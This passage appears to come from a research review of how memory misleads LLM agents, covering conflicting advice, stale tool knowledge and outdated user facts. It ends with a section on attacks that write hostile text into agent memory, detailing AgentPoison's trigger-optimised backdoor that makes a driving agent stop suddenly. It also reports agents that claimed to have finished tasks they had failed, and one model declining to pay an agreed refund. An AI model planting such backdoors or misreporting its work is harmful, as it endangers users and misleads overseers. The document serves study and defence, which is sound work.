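With conflicting advice, the three open models each solved 3 of 231 tasks. Since they all fell to the same score, the stronger models lost more. The scores were this low partly because the researchers checked, while building each task, that the trap led to a wrong path. The design also explains some of the large gain from helpful memory, because in one group of tasks that memory contained a value the agent needed.

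On MiniWoB++, whose tasks take two or three steps, persistent conflicting memory had no consistent effect (between −2.9 and +3.9 points). Chen and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with task length. However, both Qwen models lost almost the same amount on WebArena's seven-step tasks as on MemTrapBench's 15-step tasks. Very short tasks may be safer, but there is little evidence that length matters beyond that.

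### Divergence and recovery

To measure how often agents recover from a mistake, Chen and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without memory. Two runs diverge at the first step where the type of action or the number of the chosen element differs. Differences in typed text don't count. The recovery rate is the share of diverged runs that re-align with the baseline at any later step.

| Memory on WebArena | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
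|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent helpful | 25.8% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 40.3% |
| Early conflicting | 25.7% | 33.8% | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| Persistent conflicting | 32.4% | 31.4% | 12.7% | 13.0% |

The Qwen models recovered less often when the wrong advice stayed in view, but the Gemma models did not. For Qwen3.5-27B, persistent conflicting memory also lowered success about 2.4 times as much as early injection. Showing a memory once instead of at every step would be an easy way to limit the harm, although it wouldn't prevent it.

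An agent can have a high recovery rate and still fail most tasks. On MemTrapBench, 55.4% of Qwen3.5-27B's runs diverged and later re-aligned, whether the memory was conflicting or irrelevant, but the success rate was 1.3% with conflicting memory and 23.8% with irrelevant memory. Chen and colleagues explain that many early mistakes are irreversible, so returning to its usual clicks doesn't help an agent that has already submitted the wrong form. A safeguard therefore has to work before the first irreversible action.

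The measure has other weaknesses. The baseline run often fails too, so returning to it isn't always an improvement, especially if the memory was helpful. Divergence also doesn't reliably show that the agent followed the advice. On MemTrapBench, irrelevant memories made 65% to 80% of runs diverge, and conflicting memories 68% to 72%. Changes in element numbers add to this noise, which is why Chen and colleagues used the judged compliance rate for their main WebArena results.

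### Why agents seemed to prefer wrong advice

Chen and colleagues call a task weak-preference when a model run without memory doesn't commit strongly to any approach. On these tasks, the models adopted conflicting advice in 78% to 91% of cases and helpful advice in only 44% to 62%, a gap of 25 to 41 points depending on the model.

The way adoption is measured offers a simpler explanation than a preference for bad advice. Chen and colleagues annotate a memory as adopted if the agent's first action after seeing it differs from the baseline. Conflicting advice always recommends something new, but helpful advice often repeats what the agent would have done anyway. The action then stays the same, and the memory counts as not adopted.

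If an agent follows all advice with the same probability $c$, and a share $r$ of the helpful advice is redundant in this way, the measured adoption rate is $c$ for conflicting advice and $c(1-r)$ for helpful advice, a gap of $cr$. The average rates across the four models in this comparison were 86.1% for conflicting advice and 54.6% for helpful advice, which fit $r = 0.37$. Chen and colleagues estimate that helpful memory was redundant on 59% to 66% of WebArena tasks, which is more than the 37% needed to produce the whole gap.

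So the gap results mostly from the measure, though the models do have a high $c$. The judged compliance rate of 63% to 72% is probably a better estimate of $c$ than 86%, because a first action can change for reasons unrelated to the advice.

On tasks where the agent already had a strong preference, the average gap shrank to 8 points. This might mean a strong preference offers some protection, but the reported percentages imply groups of only 4 to 17 tasks. A fairer comparison would use only tasks where the helpful advice also differs from the agent's usual first action.

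The redundancy also limits a possible remedy, which is to compare the agent's next action with and without the memory and raise an alarm if they differ. This check would catch conflicting advice, but it would also flag every helpful memory that gave the agent new information.

### Formats and relevance gates

Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary memories, which a model generated from earlier runs and the program retrieved in the usual way. They compared four memory formats on all 684 tasks that don't involve maps. Raw reflections are free text about a past attempt, workflows list steps, and do/don't pairs have the same form as the handwritten memories. The gated format also uses do/don't pairs but shows only those with a relevance score of at least 3.

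| Format | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reflection | −1.3 points (p = .121) | +0.7 points (p = .265) |
| Workflow | −1.2 points (p = .250) | +1.0 points (p = .114) |
| Do/don't pairs | −1.9 points (p = .046) | +1.7 points (p = .011) |
| Do/don't pairs, gated | −2.3 points (p = .103) | −1.7 points (p = .183) |

The differences between formats in the table are too small to establish Chen and colleagues' interpretation that more structured formats amplify both the benefits and the harm of memory. Only two of the eight results fall below p = .05, even before correcting for the number of tests, and all eight changes are within the 3-point margins that apply to 684 tasks. These memories also weren't deliberately wrong, so the comparison doesn't test whether the compliance trap depends on the format.

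A memory format that suits one model may not suit another. In a related test of early do/don't memories on 611 tasks, the older Gemma-3-27B lost 3.4 points, while Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.7.

The relevance gate didn't improve on the ungated version for either model, though given the p-values, it may not have made things worse. The gate could be expected to help little, because the advice to write a review from the account dashboard is highly relevant to a task about writing a review.

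In *MemGuard*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give another example of a relevant but harmful memory. A web agent learns to edit the first row after filtering an admin table, and later edits the wrong row because the site has sorted the table differently. Their system has a model score each run on success, supporting evidence, valid actions and usefulness beyond the original task. It stores these scores with the memory and uses them when retrieving memories and when two memories conflict.

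On WebArena, MemGuard beat ReasoningBank by up to 7.9 points. A version that used the scores only to decide what to store did worse than the full system. A gate may therefore work better if it also considers whether a memory came from a sound run. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested MemGuard on memories from the agent's own runs, not on wrong advice written to look sound.

### Checking advice against the page

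Chen and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 whether an agent could find the buttons and links it needed to follow a memory's advice. At step 1, helpful and conflicting memories both scored only about 0.1 because the relevant elements were usually on later pages. By step 3, with persistent injection, helpful memories scored 0.52 to 0.60 and conflicting ones 0.44 to 0.53.

They then tested the effect directly on 32 MemTrapBench tasks. A model rewrote the conflicting advice so that it referred to buttons, colours and positions that didn't exist on the page. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 12.5% with the original advice to 40.6% with the rewritten version, and Gemma-4-26B's rose from 18.8% to 34.4%. Qwen3.5-27B completed 65.6% of the tasks without memory, so even the rewritten advice did considerable harm.

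Checking whether the named elements exist would therefore stop careless advice but let through the more harmful advice, which names real elements. A strict check at step 1 would also reject nearly all good advice. When Chen and colleagues used matching keywords and web addresses to decide when to show helpful memories on WebArena, success rose by 1.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 1.3 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

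### When and where to show a memory

On MemTrapBench, Chen and colleagues moved memories from the system instruction to a less prominent place, the bottom of each page observation. This changed the harm from conflicting advice by at most 0.5 points but reduced the gain from helpful advice by 4 to 16 points.

A warning to verify the advice before acting on it was more effective. For Qwen3.5-27B, it reduced the loss from conflicting memory by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful memory by 11.0. If $x$ is the share of retrieved memories that conflict with the task and the rest are helpful, the warning raises the success rate only if

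$$17.2x > 11.0(1-x)$$

which means that $x$ must be above 39%. This treats every failed task as equally bad. Where a wrong action could be expensive, the warning would be worthwhile at a much lower share.

Chen and colleagues also asked how much success could improve if helpful memories were better timed. Their schedule oracle uses the results to pick the schedule that worked best for each task. On WebArena, persistent helpful memory raised Qwen3.5-9B's success from 31.5% to 37.0%, while the oracle reached 46.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, persistent memory left success at 42.9%, while the oracle reached 52.9%.

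No deployed system can choose this way, because it would need to know the outcome in advance. Chance also raises the oracle's score, because a task counts as solved if any of several runs succeeds. The researchers had selected tasks whose outcomes changed, so these tasks were likely to vary. The gap of about 10 points is therefore an upper limit on what better timing could add.

A simpler policy is to try each task without memory and retry with helpful memory only if the attempt fails. On the 77 WebArena tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 40.3% to 50.6%. On MemTrapBench, a retry without memory added only 2 to 3 points, while a retry with helpful memory added 20 to 31, so most of the gain came from the memory rather than the second attempt.

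Chen and colleagues tested the retry policy only with helpful memories, but it should also limit the harm from conflicting ones, because the agent sees no memories on tasks it can solve alone. However, the agent needs to know when it has failed, and in these experiments the benchmark provided that information. The agent also needs to be able to start again, which a shopping agent can't simply do once it has paid for the wrong product.

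### When correct records mislead

An agent's own correct records can also mislead it, whereas the conflicting memories in these tests were wrong from the start. Zhu and colleagues describe an example in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Hermes retrieved a concrete procedure from a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another on a group of tasks that an agent without memory solved.

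The STRATA system links procedures whose operations are opposites, such as heating and cooling. When it retrieves one, it adds a warning not to confuse it with the other. Removing these links lowered the ScienceWorld score by 18 points, although that test has only 23 tasks. On WebArena, the score fell by 1.8 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. STRATA's memory for WebArena contained only two such links, and its list of opposites includes only heat/cool and create/delete.

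The labels STRATA attaches to memories made a larger difference on WebArena. They record the application, operation and object involved, and STRATA compares them as well as the wording. Without the labels, success fell from 45.6% to 35.7%, barely above the 34.4% without memory. Other parts of the system use the same comparison, so better retrieval may not explain the whole difference. Still, such labels could help distinguish creating an account from deleting one, even if the two requests use almost the same words.

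*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in coding agents, which can adopt wrong assumptions from memories that only superficially resemble the task.

A record with the right goal can also mislead an agent if a single detail is outdated. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent full records of successful ALFWorld runs. Its success rate fell from 72.4% without retrieved memory to 20.1%, because some actions in the records used an older syntax. Correcting 19 of 877 lines raised it to 82.1%. Cutting the uncorrected records to about an eighth of their length raised it only to 23.1%, so their length wasn't the main problem.

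These failures fit the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found in agents outside the web. Similar outputs alone don't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues ran a more convincing test with the driving agent, keeping the retrieved tasks the same but replacing the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, and its advantage grew over time when the program stored every run.

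They also tried deleting records that the agent had retrieved several times with bad results. When the true results were known, this raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network-security agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% for the network-security agent and from 37.0% to 34.0% for the driving agent. The same difficulty would arise on a live website, where there is usually no scorer, so the agent has to judge its own success.

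## Experiments with outdated memory in tool-using and coding agents

An outdated memory is hard to suspect because it often comes from a task the agent completed before a tool, a file or the user's life changed. Most experiments on outdated memory use agents that call tools or write code, where researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same.

### A calendar that renames a field

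In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. The agent sees a definition of each tool in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The definition always describes the version that is running.

1. The user asks for a meeting with Frank and Paul. The calendar's definition lists a field named `attendees`, the agent puts both names there, and the calendar stores them.
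2. The calendar switches to its other version, where the field's name is `guests`. The definition now lists `guests`, but nothing announces the change.
3. The user asks for a "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The agent's input contains the new definition and the agent's own earlier call. It writes `attendees` again.
4. The calendar ignores the unknown field, returns the same "accepted" response as for a correct call, and stores an event without participants.
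5. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

The agent here was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the same model received the second request without having done the first task, it wrote `guests` and succeeded.

Real services can also fail without reporting an error. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four of five production services ignored an unknown parameter this way. They also found that the documentation of the to-do app Todoist and two MCP servers for it are inconsistent about whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest.

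| Change | Version A | Version B | Visible in the tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | `attendees` | `guests` | Yes |
| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | Yes |
| Allowed values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | Yes |
| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekday | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

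Xu and colleagues ran the final task after an earlier task on the same version (valid experience), after one on the other version (outdated experience), or with no earlier task. The agent did the earlier task itself, and only successful attempts counted. They tested each change in both directions so that a difference in difficulty between the versions would not skew the comparison. The agent could search the current documentation at any time. In some runs the documentation was incomplete and gave only the range of a number, such as "an integer from 1 to 4", without explaining what the number meant.

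The table gives average success over six models.

| What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, listed in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Meaning of a number, complete documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number, incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |

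With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with a message that the task was done.

Whether experience pays off depends on how often tools change. If a share $d$ of tasks involve a changed tool and the documentation is incomplete, an experienced agent succeeds at a rate of

$$1.00(1-d) + 0.23d$$

which falls to the newcomer's 63% at $d \approx 0.48$. With complete documentation for the same kind of change, the break-even point is about 0.21. If the tool definition already lists the right field, newcomers always succeed, so experience can save some reading but can only lower the success rate.

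### Why the old call survives

Experienced agents searched the documentation before first changing the stored data in at most 6% of their runs, whether their experience was valid or outdated. Agents without experience searched it in every run where only the documentation listed the fields.

Success depended mostly on whether the agent checked the result afterwards. In 184 of 350 runs where the tool had a typed definition and complete documentation, the agent repeated the old usage and never looked at the stored result, and 183 of those runs failed. In another 97, the agent repeated the old usage but then read the result back, and 94 of those succeeded.

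Checking also explains most of the difference between models. With outdated experience, success ranged from 5% for MiniMax-M3 to 100% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Qwen repeated the old usage in 88% of runs, as often as the others, but it checked every time. The test didn't include the strongest current models.

More practice made things worse. With one, three and ten earlier tasks in the conversation, success after a change was 46%, 33% and 26%.

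### Four ways of storing the experience

Removing an agent's memory of old calls to solve this problem may also remove other information it needs from the same task. In another test, the user named two people as "my review panel" in the first request and later asked for a meeting with the panel. Agents without access to the earlier task succeeded in only 3% to 10% of such cases.

Xu and colleagues stored the experience in four ways. In the first, it stayed in the conversation. In the second, the agent wrote a memory file that the program showed at the start of a new session. In the third, the program retrieved only the three best-matching entries from that file. In the fourth, the agent kept the file together with a skill, a reusable Python script it had written.

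| Where the experience is stored | Success, valid | Success, outdated | First call repeats the old usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| Skill and note | 91% | 61% | 71% |

Between 60% and 73% of the memory files contained the old field or value, as did 92% of the notes that accompanied a skill. The request for the file was to include anything that would help with similar tasks, which seems to cover field names.

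The agents still put the right people in the first call in at least 95% of runs, so the record was only partly stale. Its names were correct, but another field was wrong. Deleting the record would have removed information the agent needed, so a good repair has to work on single details rather than whole records.

Written notes did less damage than the conversation. One likely reason is that agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% when the conversation was available, though Xu and colleagues didn't test the cause.

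### Warnings, instructions and checks

The next table shows the results when Xu and colleagues added something to the final task. The agent had outdated experience in the conversation, and the documentation was complete.

| Addition | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| "Read the documentation first", in the system instruction | 29% | 4.0 |
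| "Read the documentation first", in the user's message | 99% | 3.7 |
| "Check the stored result before you finish" | 91% | 6.5 |
| The service returns the stored object after each change | 79% | 4.6 |

The same instruction to read the documentation helped or hurt depending on where it was placed. When it was in the system instruction, 98% of agents followed it during the earlier task, but only 4% did during the final one. One model's reasoning included the line "I could search docs again, but I already know the format".

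Reading the documentation doesn't help if it lacks the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, the instruction in the user's message made every agent search it, but success was still only 25%. Checking the stored result raised success to 69%, with agents making 10.6 model calls per task. Agents didn't always repair an error even when it was visible. When the service returned the stored object, 59 of the 77 remaining failures were runs in which the agent received an object with the wrong content and made no second attempt.

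Success rates also depend on how researchers create the memory. Agents succeeded 88% of the time after a handwritten history that included a check of the result, because they copied the check too. They succeeded 58% of the time after a handwritten history without a check, and 46% of the time after their own earlier task. *The Compliance Trap* also used handwritten memories, so its figures may not apply to records that agents produce themselves.

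The experiments used short tasks with one change each and a minimal agent program. A program that always verifies its actions would probably lose much less.

### When the agent can see that a tool has changed

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for memory in *ScrambleToolBench*. Their agent has 28 tools with random names such as `fn_x9` and no documentation, so it has to try them out to learn what they do. It does five tasks in a row. Between tasks, 7 of the 28 names move to different tools, so an old name still works but may run a different tool.

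The memory consists of two tables, one listing recipes for tasks and one listing what each tool name supposedly does. The program shows the agent both tables at every step, and the agent edits them as it works. Four models ran with and without these tables. A stale call is a call to a tool name after that name has moved.

| Model | Stale calls per task, no memory | With memory | Completed episodes out of 20, no memory | With memory |
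|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 18 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 18 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 7 | 12 |

Memory reduced stale calls for two models, made no difference for one and increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Toh and colleagues suggest that Sonnet kept outdated entries because it updated its table badly. Yet memory increased the number of completed episodes most for Sonnet. A stale call isn't always a mistake, since the agent has to call a moved name once to learn that it has moved. The gains are uncertain, with 20 episodes per model.

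This result could be consistent with *Experience Rot*, because the agents "without memory" in ScrambleToolBench still had the whole conversation from earlier tasks, including outdated experience. The benchmark therefore compares a raw history with the same history plus an editable table. Xu and colleagues also found notes less harmful than conversation.

Errors are also easier to see in ScrambleToolBench than in *Experience Rot*. Calling a tool name that has moved returns another tool's output, whereas the calendar returns "accepted" whether or not the call is correct. Each change in ScrambleToolBench also leaves three quarters of the names in place, so much of the memory stays useful, while in the outdated condition of *Experience Rot* the one detail that matters is always wrong.

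Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Making the moved tools in ScrambleToolBench return plausible results would directly test whether visibility is the main factor.

Even with visible changes, agents made poor use of what they remembered. The seven names move in a cycle, which allows a simple search. Suppose the agent calls the old name of tool A and gets tool B. It can look up B's old name in its table and call that next, then repeat the step until A appears, after at most six extra calls. A task needs four tools, so if the table is current before the change, the expected extra cost is

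$$\left(1 - \binom{21}{4} \Big/ \binom{28}{4}\right) \times 6 \approx 4.25 \text{ calls}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about 5.6 times as much without memory as with it. With memory, it called the next name in the chain within three actions 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random choice. The tables helped it remember, but it rarely worked out from them where a missing tool had gone.

### Files that change during a task

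Information can go stale within a single task, before anything reaches long-term memory. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of a shop that lowers its threshold for free shipping from 100 to 50 after the agent has read the file containing it. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relies on the old text and answers that shipping isn't free.

They tested this on 40 questions whose evidence was in local files. A program altered a fact in a file, waited until the agent had read it, and restored the original, so the agent's context contained a value no longer in the file.

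| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Required look at the exact differences | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair of the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reopen the file. After seeing an alert, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reopened the file, but in only 2 of the 8 where it didn't.

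The automatic repair, a system called Concord, records which file each piece of context came from. After a small edit it replaces the old text, and after a large one it removes the text and makes the agent read the file again. In this test, all three models answered every question correctly with Concord, just as they did when no file changed. But the prototype only detects changes made through one editing tool, and it doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text. If the agent saves such a summary to memory, the error can remain after the repair.

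### Noticing a change and acting on it

A personal assistant has to infer from a user's remarks that an older memory no longer applies, because no program can watch a user's life the way Concord watches a file. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who once said they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The later remark doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about commuting.

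STALE has 400 such scenarios within conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, such as the user's home city. In the other half, a change in one area affects another, as with the leg and the commute. Each scenario has three questions, 1,200 in total:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds.
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
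- A practical question, such as a request for this week's commute plan, mentions neither fact but depends on the new one.

The first number in each cell is for changes to the same fact, the second for knock-on changes.

| System | Direct | Loaded | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 53% / 22% | 1% / 1% | 24% / 8% | 17.8% |
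| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the simple changes when asked directly, but accepted the outdated assumption in most of the loaded questions. A model can evidently detect that a fact has changed and still fail to use the new one.

Better search wouldn't solve this. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and loaded questions, but it still answered 56% of those direct questions and 99% of those loaded ones incorrectly. LightMem could have caught the conflict earlier, when it stored the new remark. The old memory was among the top three matches in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

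CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' prototype, resolves conflicts in the write phase. It extracts what the new session implies about the user and sorts it into categories such as health or routine. It then collects old memories from the same category, from categories that the change could affect, and from a search of the whole store. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. CUPMEM answers questions using only active memories and rejects assumptions that rest on stale ones.

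This helped most with loaded questions. On practical questions, CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model with no memory system. Even when the memory store is well maintained, the model still has to infer practical consequences, such as how a broken leg affects a commute.

STALE can't show how often CUPMEM discards memories that are still true, because every question concerns a fact that has changed. A system that marked too many memories as stale would not score lower. Some of the expected inferences are also doubtful. In one scenario, the user has settled in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but a cautious assistant might ask whether the user is travelling.

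### Correct values that agents don't use

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests whether remembered facts change what an agent does, using tasks from customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user and the agent agree on a refund in one session and revise the amount in a later one. The agent then has to pay the latest amount, which appears only in memory.

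With GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that retrieved records by similarity succeeded in 35% to 70% of these updated-fact tasks, depending on the domain. The agent succeeded in 75% to 100% with a store that overwrites old facts, and in 70% to 100% with a summary that a model rewrites after every session. With both retrieval and the overwriting store, it succeeded in 50% to 80%, because retrieval brought back the old values.

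In 55 tests with the retrieval system, the retrieved text contained the correct latest value, but the agent didn't use it in 25 of them, an ignore rate of 45%. In many of these cases the old value was there too, and the agent chose it, averaged the two or asked the user. So some of the "ignored" facts are another result of stale memory. The automatic check also misses values that the agent has reformatted, so 45% is an upper estimate.

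Mishra and Mishra separately measured stale-memory harm, the drop in success rate when outdated records are added to clean memory. With 30% stale records, the combined system's success rate fell by 25 percentage points, the only drop that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The overwriting store's rate fell by 20 points because the model that extracted its facts sometimes accepted outdated ones.

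The weakness of retrieval also appeared with newer models. In the customer-support domain, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 75% of updated-fact tasks with retrieval and 100% with either the overwriting store or the summary.

Given complete transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time, while every other model in the study reached 100%. It quoted the right amount but declined to pay it, noting that the only source for the figure was its own messages repeating what the user had said. The study counts this as a failure, but the same caution could stop an attacker who had planted a false agreement. This observation comes from a single group of 50 sessions.

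In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller test in which an agent works with real calendars, files and e-mail. They moved essential instructions for four tasks from the prompt into memory and then tampered with the memory. Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 67.3 out of 100 with clean memory, 44.0 with irrelevant entries added, 37.3 with contradictory versions and 33.8 with plausible wrong values.

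One task, whose score fell from 77 to 23 in all three cases, accounts for much of this drop. Without that task, the averages are 64.0, 51.0, 42.0 and 37.3. The order stays the same, but results from three or four tasks with one model are only tentative evidence that wrong content does more damage than clutter.

### What earlier coding sessions leave behind

Coding agents return to the same project many times, and later work may need rules, explanations and warnings from earlier sessions. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests this with 60 sequences of three sessions each. The first two sessions might establish that a reviewer's preference applies to only one module, that a newer design has replaced an old one, or that a test failed by chance. The third is a programming task that depends on this information.

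In a typical sequence, a reviewer requires all future exports in a module to carry a private marker, a random string that appears in neither the third task's instructions nor the files the agent can read. Hidden tests run the finished code and pass it only if the marker is exactly right.

Each system attempted the 60 tasks three times, for a total of 180 runs. The agent passed 21 runs without memory, 82 with a word-for-word record of earlier events, 83 with a system that adds categorised notes to the raw record, and 97 with the commercial memory service Mem0, set to store the literal text. Memory clearly helped, but the tasks are designed to be nearly impossible without it. Singh doesn't claim that any of the three memory systems is better than the others.

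The hidden tests also detect mistakes such as using superseded information or applying a rule too widely. In the original version of the study, the systems used superseded information in 756 of 3,780 checks (20%). A separate measure of harmful retrieved memories was zero for every system, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

Singh's system includes steps to suppress stale notes and repair contradictions, but the results show little sign that they helped. The version with only categorised notes passed 80 of 180 runs, compared with 79 without the suppression step and 88 without the repair step. Exact wording mattered more, since 18 of 22 sequences in an earlier set needed a string, format or rule that the stored text contained word for word.

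Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MemDev-Bench* from real project histories. They matched 555 programming tasks with 4,869 earlier ones from the same repositories and labelled each earlier task as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated. They removed earlier tasks that gave away the solution. In the experiments, the agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash) worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system stored its experience. The agent then attempted the later task with the memory frozen.

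They also had to restrict web access, because the agent solved 93% of 344 tasks without any memory when the web was open, often by finding the published fix. It solved 73% after they blocked those sources.

The main test uses 133 tasks that the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts without memory. In three new attempts without memory, it solved 35.3%, which is the baseline. Rescue is the gain on attempts that would otherwise fail, and harm is the loss on attempts that would otherwise succeed. Each cell gives rescue and then harm, in percentage points.

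| Memory | Related history only | Unrelated tasks added | Longer project history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | 12.2 / 8.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 | 11.8 / 7.5 |
| A-Mem | 11.4 / 6.3 | 10.4 / 7.6 | 13.2 / 6.9 |
| Mem0 | 12.5 / 7.8 | 11.1 / 8.3 | 11.9 / 6.1 |

The net gain from memory is rescue minus harm. For A-Mem, a system that links notes to each other, it was 5.1 points with related history, which raised the success rate to 40.4%. Net gains in the table range from 2.0 to 6.3 points, while the baseline varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Memory probably helped, but much less than in DreamBench-SWE, where the task depended on memory.

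Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to agents reusing a memory without checking whether it applied to the current task. They also conclude that unrelated history tends to increase the harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Harm rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points when they added unrelated tasks to the related ones, but it was lower with the longer project histories, which consist mostly of other work.

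Raw trajectories cut the average number of steps from about 185 to 142 with related history and to about 114 with the larger histories, apparently because they preserve process details that summaries leave out. But they required 16 to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with 6 to 7 million for A-Mem.

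## Experiments in which the attacker edits the agent's plan or memory

The previous two sections covered misleading records that arose without an attacker. The most direct way to study an attack is to write hostile text into an agent's memory or plan and see what the agent does. The main experiments of this kind, none of which used WebArena, cover five web agents and three non-web agents.

### What write access assumes

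A planted record does harm only if the text enters memory ($W$), the agent retrieves it in a later task ($R$) and the agent then does what the attacker wants ($A$):

$$P(W \cap R \cap A) = P(W)\,P(R \mid W)\,P(A \mid W \cap R)$$

A researcher who writes the record sets $P(W)$ to 1. One who edits the agent's current plan also sets $P(R \mid W)$ to 1, so the experiment tests only whether the agent obeys the hostile text once it sees it. Failures in storage can't hide a weakness in the agent's behaviour. But the result isn't an estimate of risk. If an attack succeeds in 60% of tests with write access, and a real attacker could get the text into memory 5% of the time, the overall rate is at most 3%.

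Researchers who assume write access argue that attackers can sometimes get it through the unprotected files, outside services and browser extensions described earlier. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Claude keep conversation histories on their providers' servers, whereas many agents store theirs on the user's device or with another company. They also cite a DeepSeek database that was publicly accessible in January 2025 and exposed chat contexts and access tokens. To attack an agent's memory, someone would have to change such data as well as read it.

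How convincing this threat is depends on how the attacker reaches the agent's plan or memory. An attacker who controls a browser extension may be able to read the user's address without tricking the agent into sending it. A shared memory service is a better example, because someone might be able to add records to it without access to the user's device or accounts.

### AgentPoison

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted records in the memories of an agent that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions from Wikipedia passages, and one that managed health records. The attack is a backdoor, meaning that the agent behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, in this case a short string of words. Each planted record pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful response, such as stopping the car suddenly. When a user's request contains the same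 trigger, the agent should retrieve the planted records and copy the response.

Random words wouldn't reliably have this effect, so Chen, Xiang and colleagues searched for a trigger that gives requests an unusual position in the embedding space. Let $E(q_j \oplus x)$ be the vector of request $q_j$ with trigger $x$ added, $\bar{E}(x)$ the average of these vectors over a set of requests $Q$, and $c_1, \dots, c_N$ the centres of clusters of ordinary records. The search minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

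$$L_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n,j} \|E(q_j \oplus x) - c_n\|, \qquad L_{\text{cpt}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j} \|E(q_j \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x)\|$$

A low $L_{\text{uni}}$ means requests with the trigger are far from ordinary records. A low $L_{\text{cpt}}$ means these requests are close to each other, and so to the planted records. The search also favours triggers that read fluently and make the model more likely to produce the harmful action. Without the $L_{\text{uni}}$ term, retrieval success on the driving agent fell from 80.0% to 57.4%.

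The attacker therefore needs write access to the memory, a copy of the embedding model and some way to get the trigger into the user's request. The copy of the embedding model is the least strict requirement, because triggers often worked with other embedding models, including an OpenAI model that Chen, Xiang and colleagues could only query.

The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. The 80% corresponds to retrieval, since all the retrieved records were poisoned in 81.2% of tests. The final harmful outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests. The poisoning rate was 0.09% in the driving agent's memory (20 planted records among about 23,000) but nearly 0.3% in the health-records agent's (2 among about 700).

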